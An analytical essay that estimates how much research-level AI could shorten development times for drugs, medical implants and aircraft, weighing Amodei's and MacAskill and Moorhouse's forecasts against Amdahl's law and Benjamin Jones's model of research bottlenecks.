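# How far AI-accelerated research could shorten development timelines for hardware and biotechnology

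## What it means to shorten a development timeline

Development time is the calendar time from the start of a technology's development to its first approved or commercial use. A new medicine commonly takes 12 to 15 years and a complex implant about 13, while certification alone can take five to nine years for a new type of aircraft. Researchers spend part of this time thinking, which includes reading, choosing what to try, designing it and interpreting the results. The rest goes to processes that happen at their own pace, such as cells growing, parts wearing out, patients responding to treatment or a factory being built. AI systems now do a growing share of the thinking. How much they could shorten development depends on how much of the time is spent thinking, which varies by technology.

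### How drugs, implants and machines reach the market

A drug project begins with discovery. Researchers pick a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease, look for a molecule that acts on it, and modify that molecule until it is potent and stable enough to justify further work. They then test the candidate in cells and animals, mostly to establish whether people could safely take it. Human trials follow in three phases. In phase I, doctors give the drug to a small group, traditionally healthy volunteers, to look for harm and find a dose. In phase II, they try it in patients with the disease, which gives the first real sign of whether it works. In phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Phase III usually includes the pivotal trial, whose result the company will use to support approval. A regulator then reviews the evidence;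 in the United States, this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

In 2010, Paul and colleagues published a widely used estimate of how long each stage of drug development takes. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016), in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, report it as 4.5 years for discovery, one year for preclinical tests, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years for the three trial phases, and 18 months from submission to launch, for a total of 13.5 years. In the same estimate, 51% of projects survive discovery, 69% of those get through preclinical tests, 12.8% of those get through all the human trials, and 91% of those pass review. Only 4.1% of projects, or about one in 24, therefore complete every stage.

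OpenAI's policy paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) cites three newer measurements: a median of 8.3 years of clinical development, a 7.9% chance that a drug entering phase I reaches approval, and 9.9 months of FDA review. The 8.3 years come from *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (2022), in which Brown, Wobst and colleagues used FDA review documents to time successful drugs from the first human study to approval. That period includes the FDA's review, so adding the 9.9 months would count the review twice. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* separates development from review for 340 treatments that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time between applying to start human testing and applying for approval was 6.0 years for treatments that used at least one of the FDA's expedited programs and 7.2 years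 for the others. With review included, the medians were 7.0 and 8.3 years.

The 7.9% success rate has since fallen. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports a rate of 6.7% on data for 2014 to 2023, with phase II the hardest stage, which only 28% of programs pass. Of these figures, only the review time has clearly improved. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found a median review time of 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012.

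Development times for individual drugs can differ widely from these medians. Among infectious-disease medicines registered in Europe, *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median clinical development time of 7.3 years, but two COVID-19 vaccines took eight months and the antibiotic oritavancin took 223 months, more than 18 years. Oritavancin's developers had to adjust the manufacturing process several times. Nearly all such statistics also include only approved drugs, since a failed drug has no approval date to mark the end of its development.

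An implant such as a pacemaker follows a similar route. Engineers write up a proof of concept, build prototypes and test them on the bench and in animals. Doctors then run a feasibility study in a few dozen patients for a first look at safety and performance, followed by a pivotal trial in several hundred. *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) models this route for the highest-risk class of devices, with 60 months for the nonclinical stage, 28 for the feasibility study, 56.9 for the pivotal trial and 17.4 for FDA review.

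Those durations can't simply be added together, because some stages have gaps between them and others overlap. On average, the pivotal trial starts 37.2 months after the feasibility study does, which leaves a gap of about nine months between the two. The company files for approval 42.4 months into the pivotal trial, when the trial still has more than a year to run. The route takes 157 months, or 13 years, counted from the start of each stage to the start of the next. Of all projects, 13.7% complete it, as do 29.2% of those that reach a feasibility study, so a device that gets as far as its first patients is about four times as likely to reach the market as a drug. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of devices, because the model assumes that every completed pivotal trial leads to an application. The weakest estimate is the 60 months for the stage where AI has most to offer.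 It rests on interviews with nine experts, whereas the later durations come from trial registries and FDA files.

Machines outside medicine don't need human trials. Engineers design the machine, build a prototype, test it until something cracks, wears or overheats, and redesign it. Some machines then need a regulator's certificate, and all of them need a production line that can make copies as good as the prototype. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says certification takes five to nine years for a new aircraft type and three to five for a modified one. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, a modified type, in January 2012 and completed certification in March 2017. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a seven-phase process that ends with one certificate for the design and another for production. EASA's *Aircraft certification* explains that the European regulator sets a five-year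 period for large aircraft, which it can extend. All these periods start at or after the application, so they exclude early design work.

Military hardware is no quicker to develop. The GAO, which audits spending for the US Congress, found in July 2026 that the costliest American weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon intends its faster route to take five years, but some programs entered it with technologies that needed longer. Failure rates for machines are hard to find because a firm that drops a design seldom has to register the attempt. Another GAO report describes one example of failure, an augmented-reality headset for soldiers that the US Army has pursued through three separate efforts over eight years without an operational product.

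| | Drug | Complex implant | New aircraft type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, design and early tests | 5.5 years | 5.0 years | partly outside the certification figure |
| Human trials | 6.5 years | 6.6 years | none |
| Review or certification | 1.5 years, to launch | 1.5 years | 5 to 9 years, with tests |
| Total | 13.5 years | 13.1 years | longer than certification alone |
| Share of projects that succeed | 4.1% | 13.7% | no comparable figure |
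| Source | Schuhmacher and colleagues | Sertkaya and colleagues | FAA |

In both medical columns, the work before the first patient takes about 40% of the time and human trials take about half. If that early work took no time and nothing else changed, both products would still take eight years to develop.

### Research-level AI, and AI in late 2026

Research-level AI means an AI system that does the thinking work of a scientist or engineer at least as well as a human expert. It doesn't have to do physical work, so it could plan an experiment and interpret the result without being able to pick up a pipette. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) likewise divides biomedical research into eight cognitive tasks, from reading the literature to publishing, and one physical task, carrying out the experiment.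 The paper's "maximum-level" AI does expert-level research with little or no human supervision, and in its most advanced form it also runs the robots. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, sets a higher intellectual standard in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defining "powerful AI" as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In parts of mathematics and programming, they may already meet the definition of research-level AI. Researchers can check answers quickly in both fields, but not in most experimental sciences. In biology, companies have used AI to design gene editors and drug molecules, some of which have entered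 human trials, but everyday use is more modest. OpenAI counted about 200,000 people a week using ChatGPT for graduate-level or professional life-science work in spring 2026, and about three quarters of them used it to find, compare and synthesize literature. In laboratory science as a whole, current systems best fit what Hebenstreit and colleagues call "next-level" AI, which automates part of the research cycle but still needs a good deal of human intervention.

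### Shorter projects and more projects

People who say that AI will speed up science may mean either of two changes, which can happen independently. One is a shorter development time, so that a given drug or machine arrives sooner. The other is a higher rate of progress, which is how much a whole field advances per year.

In a field where every project takes ten years, one team working on one project at a time delivers one product a decade. A hundred teams with staggered starting dates deliver ten products a year. The rate of progress is a hundred times higher, but each product still takes ten years. If all hundred teams started on the same day, the field would deliver nothing for a decade and then a hundred products at once.

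Drug development has behaved rather like this, with more drugs approved each year but no shorter trials. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues counted an average of 23 new drugs a year approved in the United States from 1980 to 1992 and 45 a year from 2012 to 2022. OpenAI cites an average clinical trial length of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 and 89.8 months in 2014–2018. The latest data show the same pattern. *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a large clinical-trials company, counts 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025, more than the year before. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that the duration of clinical development rose from 8.9 to 10 years in 2025. IQVIA's ten years and the 8.3 years of Brown and colleagues come from different samples,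 so the difference between them isn't evidence of a slowdown. The rise within IQVIA's own series is better evidence, although the figure fluctuates and was already 9.7 years in 2023.

The number of drug approvals is a crude measure of progress, since a drug that barely improves on an existing one counts as much as a cure. But it is enough to show that a field can double its output while each product takes as long to develop as before.

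Because most drug candidates fail, how soon patients get the first treatment that works depends on how many candidates developers try at once, as well as on how long each takes to develop. At a 6.7% success rate, 15 candidates entering phase I yield one approval on average, and if their chances are independent there is still about a one-in-three chance that all 15 fail. Trying them one after another could take a very long time, while trying all 15 at once takes one development time but requires paying for 15 sets of trials. AI that produces many more good candidates could therefore bring a treatment for a particular disease forward by decades, even without shortening any trial, provided that someone pays for the trials and enough patients enroll.

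### A time budget

To see where AI could save time on a single project, it helps to split development time into parts:

*total time = thinking time + (number of rounds × time per round) + human trials + review + building capacity*

A round is one cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and each round needs the result of the one before. A chemist who makes a batch of molecules, tests them and uses the results to choose the next batch has completed one round. Thinking time is the time spent on reading, planning and analysis while no experiment is running. Building capacity means putting up the factory, or whatever else the product needs before people can use it in quantity. For an aircraft, the human-trials term is zero and certification replaces review, although many certification tests are themselves further rounds. Every term except perhaps the first includes some irreducible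 time, which is the waiting that biology, chemistry or physics imposes however clever the researcher is.

The drug estimate from the table can fill in the budget, with one assumption. It gives 5.5 years for discovery and preclinical work but does not split them into thinking and experiments. Suppose the split is 1.5 years of thinking and 16 rounds of three months each, and suppose that the company builds its factory while the trials run:

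1.5 + (16 × 0.25) + 6.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 13.5 years

An AI system that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total to 12 years. A system that thought no faster than people do, but chose its experiments so well that eight rounds were enough, would cut it to 11.5. With both gains, the total would be 10 years, and the speed-up factor (the old duration divided by the new one) would be 13.5 / 10 = 1.35. The split is invented, so the numbers only illustrate that better thinking can save time both by being faster and by making some experiments unnecessary, and that the second saving may be larger.

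The budget adds up the time each part takes, so a real project can finish sooner by running some parts at the same time. Building capacity is the easiest part to overlap. A company can build a factory during the trials if it accepts the risk of owning a plant for a product that fails, and that risk is large at the success rates above. Review can overlap with the end of the trials. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues describe how reviewers in the FDA's fast-track program can start on parts of an application before the company submits the rest. The average implant maker files while its pivotal trial is still under way. Thinking can overlap with almost anything, since a team can analyze one experiment while running the next.

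Rounds cannot overlap, because each one by definition needs the result of the one before. A team can run a thousand experiments in parallel within a round, and may need fewer rounds as a result, but it cannot start round five until it has the results of round four. Likewise, the first human trial cannot start until the animal safety tests it depends on are done, and a regulator cannot give a final verdict until the decisive data exist. When parts of development do overlap, the total time is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, so saving time on a step outside that chain does not bring the product out any sooner.

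A development timeline also includes the gaps between steps. For drugs, the IQVIA Institute found that the intervals between one trial and the next grew by three months in 2025. The executive writing in Applied Clinical Trials attributes such delays to late decisions, misaligned resources and teams that are not ready for the next phase. The budget includes this waiting in its human trials term, although much of it is thinking and paperwork, so AI could speed up part of that term but not all of it.

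### When the clock starts

Two people can agree on every number in the budget and still give different timelines if they start counting at different times. Suppose research-level AI arrives at the end of 2029 and cuts the development time of a new drug from 13 years to seven. The first drug to get the full benefit reaches patients at the end of 2036, seven years after research-level AI arrives and ten years after December 2026. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes Amodei's 2024 forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, which counts from the arrival of powerful AI.

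Projects already under way when research-level AI arrives can save time only in the stages they have left. A drug halfway through phase III has finished discovery, so the savings would come mostly from data analysis and the application. A project that is still choosing a target can save time at every stage. Approvals in the first few years after the AI arrives would therefore come largely from projects planned before then, and would understate what it can do.

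A development timeline can also be measured from a point long before the project starts. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, traced the growth of research on the targets of 138 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. For the median product, research on the target began in 1974, and first clinical trials came 28 years after that start and approval 36 years after it. No product won approval before research on its target had passed a statistical threshold of maturity. Development took 11.5 years when trials began before that threshold, compared with 8.5 years when they began after it.

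A new drug takes a bit over a decade from the start of a company's project, so "years instead of decades" exaggerates how much time there is to save. It takes more than three decades from the first serious research on the drug's target, and most of that time is spent slowly accumulating knowledge before anyone has a candidate to test. Those early decades consist almost entirely of thinking and rounds of experiments, with no trials or regulatory review to wait for. A forecaster who includes them will find far more room for AI to save time than one who counts only the company's project.

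## The argument that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade

Some forecasters expect that once AI can do research as well as people, technology will advance about ten times as fast as it does now, so that a hundred years of progress would take ten. Two detailed versions of the argument come from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, and from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Amodei reasons from the history of biology, while MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse use an economic model of growth. For drugs, implants and machines, the argument needs four premises:

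1. AI will supply vastly more research labor than people do now.
2. Progress rises with the amount of research labor.
3. Slow or scarce physical experiments will not cancel the gain.
4. Developers and regulators can shorten human testing and permission enough to matter.

The first two premises are nearly enough to support the argument for a theorem or a piece of software. The argument for a new machine also requires the third, and for a drug or an implant it requires all four. Both works focus mostly on the first two.

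### How much research labor AI could supply

Amodei's essay describes a "powerful AI" that can work alone on a task for weeks and do anything a very capable person could do from a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory staff or robots. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each thinking at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world has about ten million working researchers, so one million copies at ten times human speed would match their combined hours of thought.

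MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year, running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing as the year before, and AI companies have about 2.5 times as much computing to run models on. These trends multiply the possible number of AI researchers by 25 each year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and the other improvements slow down, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

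That comparison somewhat favors AI. It counts a more efficient model as extra researchers but leaves out the better instruments and software that human researchers get each year. The trends also depend on one another, since investors would probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving. And the growth matters only once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, because a negligible contribution may still be negligible after growing 25-fold.

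The paper's evidence that AI would reach this point was mostly AI's rapidly rising scores on science and coding tests, which are a poor guide to whether a system can run a research program. The evidence is much better now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But AI can do most of a task without making the whole job much faster. AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic when Amodei estimated, in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15 to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier.

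In the same interview, Amodei was 90% confident that the country of geniuses would exist within ten years and had a hunch, which he gave about even odds, that it would take one to three. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. Amodei's main technical doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. His argument about biology depends on discoveries of this kind.

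### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He proposes asking of each task how much being smarter helps, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", and lists five factors that can hold those returns down:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
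- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and a much better computer extends the forecast only a little.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimeter before it becomes unreliable.

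Amodei expects most of these limits, except physical laws, to loosen with time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments might develop a cell culture that answers the same question sooner, and one that lacks data might design an instrument to collect it. In biology, he thinks the first three limits matter most, and that human constraints come in at clinical trials.

### One major discovery a year

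How much faster could biology go within these limits? Amodei's answer rests on a claim about where its progress comes from. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique that many other researchers can then use, drives more than half of all progress in the field. His examples include CRISPR, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, which makes neurons fire in response to light. He believes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and gives three reasons:

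- A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck.
- Scientists could often have made them years earlier.
- They often come from small, scrappy projects that few people thought promising, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money.

He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue many at once.

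Amodei's estimate that tools drive "more than half" of progress is a guess, with no count of discoveries behind it. If tools drive half of progress and arrive ten times as often, while everything else continues at its current rate, total progress rises only 5.5-fold (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), not tenfold. His forecast therefore depends on the rest of biology speeding up as well, and he does say that it mostly follows from the tools. But McNamee and colleagues' 36-year median from target research to approved drug suggests that it can follow slowly.

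The first and third reasons are suggestive but weak. A scientist who has made one great discovery gets more money, better students and first use of new equipment, and so has a better chance of making another even without unusual skill. People remember the scrappy projects that worked, and without knowing how many failed, it's hard to tell whether the successes came from ingenuity or from a large number of cheap attempts. AI could supply either, but the attempts would need laboratory space as well as ideas.

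### Was CRISPR available 25 years earlier?

The second reason is the easiest to check because Amodei gives a date. He writes that people had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

The actual history gives him less support. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium but did not know what they were for. The link with immunity came only in 2005, when three groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They needed databases of bacterial and viral genomes to see the match, and the first complete bacterial genome had appeared only in 1995. Scientists at Danisco, a food ingredients company, confirmed the immune function by experiment in 2007. Emmanuelle Charpentier's group found a missing component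 in 2011, and in 2012 Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could program the system to cut DNA at a chosen place. Within months, other laboratories had used it to edit human cells.

A genius in 1987 probably couldn't have invented CRISPR editing by thinking harder, because the necessary data didn't exist. Better thinking could have avoided a delay of closer to seven years than 25, and some of those seven years went to experiments that had to be done in sequence. Some of the delay also came from having to persuade other people, such as journals and funders, which a smarter researcher would still have had to do. Francisco Mojica, who led one of the three groups, spent more than a year finding a journal that would publish the result. Amodei similarly attributes the delay in developing mRNA vaccines, another of his examples, to a lack of support from other scientists.

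I think the history does support a more modest version of the claim, that once the data exist, a system that reads everything could notice an important pattern years before people do. Anthropic has started to test this with a biology research group it formed in spring 2026. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a first result, which its AI model Claude reached with only high-level direction from scientists. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude analyzed more than 200,000 sequences and that researchers then confirmed the finding in the laboratory.

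Shortening a search from years to months would be a real gain. But *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the company's experts don't yet know what the system does or whether it will be useful, and *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes a dispute over the discovery. The work is closer to the first observation of CRISPR sequences in 1987 than to the 2012 demonstration that Cas9 could be programmed to cut DNA. The time the remaining steps take, if they lead anywhere, will be better evidence about Amodei's claim than the discovery itself.

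*Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to *Machines of Loving Grace* published by Asimov Press, shares its hopes for biology but identifies slow experiments and the complexity of living things as the first obstacles to overcome. Overcoming them would allow scientists to build broadly useful AI models of cells, which would make tools like CRISPR much easier to invent. On this account, experiments have to become faster before scientists can make many of the discoveries that Amodei hopes will speed up everything else.

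### Why ten years and not one

If major discoveries came ten times as often, five to ten years would bring the 50 to 100 years of progress that Amodei forecasts. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, although both would require progress at least 100 times as fast as today's. The difference is that five to ten years leaves more time for steps that have to happen in order.

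Suppose a new kind of microscope needs four rounds of building and testing, at six months each. A million AI researchers could develop a hundred different microscopes at the same time, but none would be ready in less than two years. Ten years is enough time to finish the microscopes, use them, and build something else on what they reveal, but one year is too short to finish even one. Amodei describes this delay as unavoidable, but with "massive parallelism" still possible. His forecast is therefore mainly about the rate of progress, not the time needed to develop any one technology.

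His public statements have since become shorter and bolder. In September 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported his prediction that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* notes that the 2024 essay set a different goal for each disease. The essay predicted that most cases of cancer would be eliminated, that Alzheimer's would be prevented, though existing damage might be very hard to reverse, and that treatment for heart disease would improve.

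The dates are still roughly consistent. If powerful AI arrives between early 2027 and early 2029, as Amodei guessed in the interview with Patel, a deadline in late 2036 leaves it about eight to ten years. But the newer forecast is about particular diseases rather than the pace of a whole field, and it comes from a company that was selling shares at the time. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that pharmaceutical executives and medical experts doubt it because AI cannot bypass trials and approval. This is an objection to the third and fourth premises, and someone could hold it while accepting everything Amodei says about discovery.

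### A model of research and progress

Amodei's case for the second premise relies on examples. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation that economists call an idea production function:

*growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)*

*S* is research effort, measured as an effective number of researchers. *A* is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

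- **λ (lambda) is the penalty for working in parallel.** Economists call this effect "stepping on toes", because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 there is no penalty. At 0.75, the paper's value, 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast.
- **β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.** Economists call this "fishing out". The paper uses 2.4, which means that each time technology doubles, keeping up the same growth rate takes about nine times as many researchers.

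Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers worldwide has risen about 20-fold since 1930 while technology has advanced no faster. This is evidence against the view that more researchers bring proportionally more progress. Amodei could reply that his argument is about talent rather than numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some support for that reply in research by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent crowding penalty to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. Adding more copies of one AI model wouldn't lower average ability in this way.

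In this model, "technology" means productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. On the usual path, research effort grows 4% a year and technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. After a century, productivity is about 3.5 times its starting level.

Fitting the same improvement into a decade requires two increases in research effort. First, effort must rise about 21.5-fold, or 10^(1/0.75), to make progress ten times as fast, because of the penalty for parallel work. Effort must then grow 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Ten years of 40% growth is a 29-fold increase, and 21.5 × 29 is about 620, which is the source of the paper's statement that research effort must rise at least 600-fold.

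The calculation assumes that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day. If effort instead climbs at a steady rate from today's level, it must rise about 2,700-fold under the same equation, because the later years must make up for a slow start. MacAskill and Moorhouse, solving numerically, get about one doubling a year, or roughly 1,000-fold in all.

The result depends heavily on the penalty for parallel work. The table repeats the 620-fold calculation for other values of λ, adjusting β each time so that the model still fits the same history. The last column shows how much progress a decade would bring in the paper's conservative scenario, in which effort grows fivefold a year.

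| λ | Immediate jump in effort | Total rise needed over the decade | Years of progress in the conservative scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 10-fold | 290-fold | 310 |
| 0.75 (the paper's value) | 21.5-fold | 620-fold | 280 |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 2,900-fold | 220 |
| 0.25 | 10,000-fold | 290,000-fold | 86 |

(MacAskill and Moorhouse report more than 300 years for the second row, a small difference that changes nothing in the argument.)

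A λ of 0.5 requires ten times as much research effort as no penalty, but the conservative scenario still delivers far more than a century of progress. It falls short only if the penalty is much harsher than economists usually estimate. However, those estimates come from periods when research effort grew by a few percent a year. Nobody has seen it grow ten-million-fold in a decade, and the penalty might get worse as it does.

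A footnote in the paper, which credits the economist Phil Trammell, explores that possibility. AI researchers would first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide up, leaving work that increasingly has to happen in sequence. In Trammell's version, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times as fast. But effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, so growth over all ten years adds up to about 70 years of progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this model their case "no longer seems clear".

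It seems safe to assume that more research labor brings more progress. Whether it would bring a century of progress in a decade depends on how progress scales when research labor grows far beyond the range anyone has measured.

### The allowance for physical experiments

The equation above counts only thinking as an input to research. Research also takes laboratories, equipment and waiting, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in thinking from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They then compare this with the growth projected in their conservative case. Their text gives that growth as ten-billion-fold, but their table gives ten-million-fold, which is still 1,000 times the required increase.

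The extra factor of ten comes from a formula that splits research effort into thinking and physical inputs. Thinking gets a weight of 0.7, because labor accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. With that weight and no growth in laboratories, the conservative scenario brings about 170 years of progress in a decade instead of 280. Giving physical inputs more weight lowers the result to about 103 years if the weight for thinking is 0.5, and to 46 years if it is 0.3.

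I don't think the 70% figure can support this conclusion. It describes how organizations divide their budgets when thinking is expensive, which is little evidence about what would happen if thinking were nearly free and laboratory time were scarce. The choice of formula matters even more. In this one, more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If laboratory capacity stays fixed, each doubling of thinking raises total research effort by 62%, no matter how many doublings came before. But a team waiting for a two-year durability test to finish can't replace the result with more thinking. Under a formula in which the scarcest input limits the total, extra thinking would soon stop helping.

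MacAskill and Moorhouse give other reasons for optimism. AI could put enormous effort into designing the most informative experiments, learn more from old data, and use simulations in fields such as materials science. Demand for experiments would also attract money to build more laboratories. These all seem likely to help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't quantify any of them in a way that would justify a factor of ten rather than a hundred or a million.

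### A century of progress without new medicines

Even if the model is right, it describes an average across all technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this to defend their conclusion, arguing that "even if there were no progress at all in medicine", enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could still add up to a century's worth. For example, if half of technology advanced 20 times as fast as usual and the other half stood still, the simple average would be a tenfold speed-up.

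The averaging is more complicated than that, as they acknowledge in a footnote. When one part of an economy becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and its share of total output can shrink. American farming employed much of the workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of national output. If software advances very quickly, it could likewise count for less and less in the average, and slower fields would count for more.

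The paper predicts that drug development will be one of the slower fields, because its experiments are slow and expensive. It also allows for a lag of a few years between the growth in AI research and the start of the faster decade. It puts the odds of a century of progress in a decade at better than even, but this is not a forecast for any particular drug, implant or machine, so a reader could accept it and still expect the next complex implant to take 13 years.

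## How tasks AI cannot do limit the speed-up

MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula assumes that thinking can substitute for experiments. If it can't, the experiments limit the overall speed-up, as described by Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Economists have built similar models of research, in which AI brings a modest gain when it does only some of the work and a very large one when it does nearly all of it.

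### Amdahl's law

Suppose a crop experiment takes nine months, three for planning and analysis and six for the plants to grow. An AI system that does the planning and analysis ten times as fast cuts those three months to about nine days, so the experiment takes 6.3 months and the speed-up factor is 9 / 6.3 = 1.43. If planning and analysis took no time, the experiment would still last the six months the plants need to grow, for a factor of 1.5. After the first tenfold improvement saves 2.7 months, further improvements to planning and analysis can save at most another 0.3 months.

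The computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward the general rule in 1967:

*speed-up factor = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)*

Here *p* is the share of the original time that goes to the part AI can speed up, and *N* is how many times faster that part becomes. The overall speed-up factor can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large *N* gets. The ceiling is 2 if AI can speed up half of the work, 10 if it can speed up 90%, and 100 if it can speed up 99%. For the 13.5-year drug project in Schuhmacher and colleagues' estimate, the ceiling is 13.5 / 8, or about 1.7, even if AI eliminates all the work before human trials.

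Amdahl's law describes how long a fixed job takes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) notes the computer scientist John Gustafson's counterpoint that people with more processors can take on bigger jobs instead of finishing the same job sooner. In research, taking on bigger jobs would raise the rate of progress without shortening any project.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law counts time. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to money. He treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, designing a molecule, running a test and analyzing the result. People can do any of these tasks and machines can do some of them, where "machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks so as to make as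 much progress as possible. How much AI helps then depends on three quantities:

- the share of tasks that machines do
- how good the machines are at those tasks
- a bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), which determines how far good work on one task can make up for poor work on another

Progress in the model is a kind of average of the output, *r*, of all the tasks, and θ determines which kind:

*progress is proportional to (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)*

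The table applies this to two equally important tasks. Both start with an output of 1, and one then becomes 100 times as productive.

| θ | Kind of average | Combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic mean | 50.5 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 10 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 1.98 |
| −∞ | the smaller value | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so making one task infinitely productive brings only a limited gain. Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean of the speeds at which a laboratory does its tasks. A task done at speed *r* takes time 1 / *r*, so the harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average time per task.

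### From 1.44 to 225 times the progress

About a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to things other than labor. Jones uses that third as the machine share and −1 as his main value of θ. For machines that become infinitely good at some tasks, his formulas then simplify to:

*maximum gain in progress = 1 / u²*

where *u* is the share of today's spending that goes to all the other tasks. The last column of the table contains Jones's results, and the column before it shows what Amdahl's law would give for the same shares.

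| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | u | Gain under Amdahl's law (1 / u) | Gain in Jones's model (1 / u²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All of these and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| All of these and 53% of human tasks | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10 |
| All of these and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

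Jones's gains are larger because the laboratory can reallocate its budget. Once machines are infinitely good at their tasks, those tasks cost almost nothing, so the laboratory can spend the third of its budget that used to go to them on human tasks. Spending on human tasks rises from two thirds of the budget to all of it, a factor of 1.5. Multiplying this by the 1.5 from Amdahl's law gives a total gain of 2.25.

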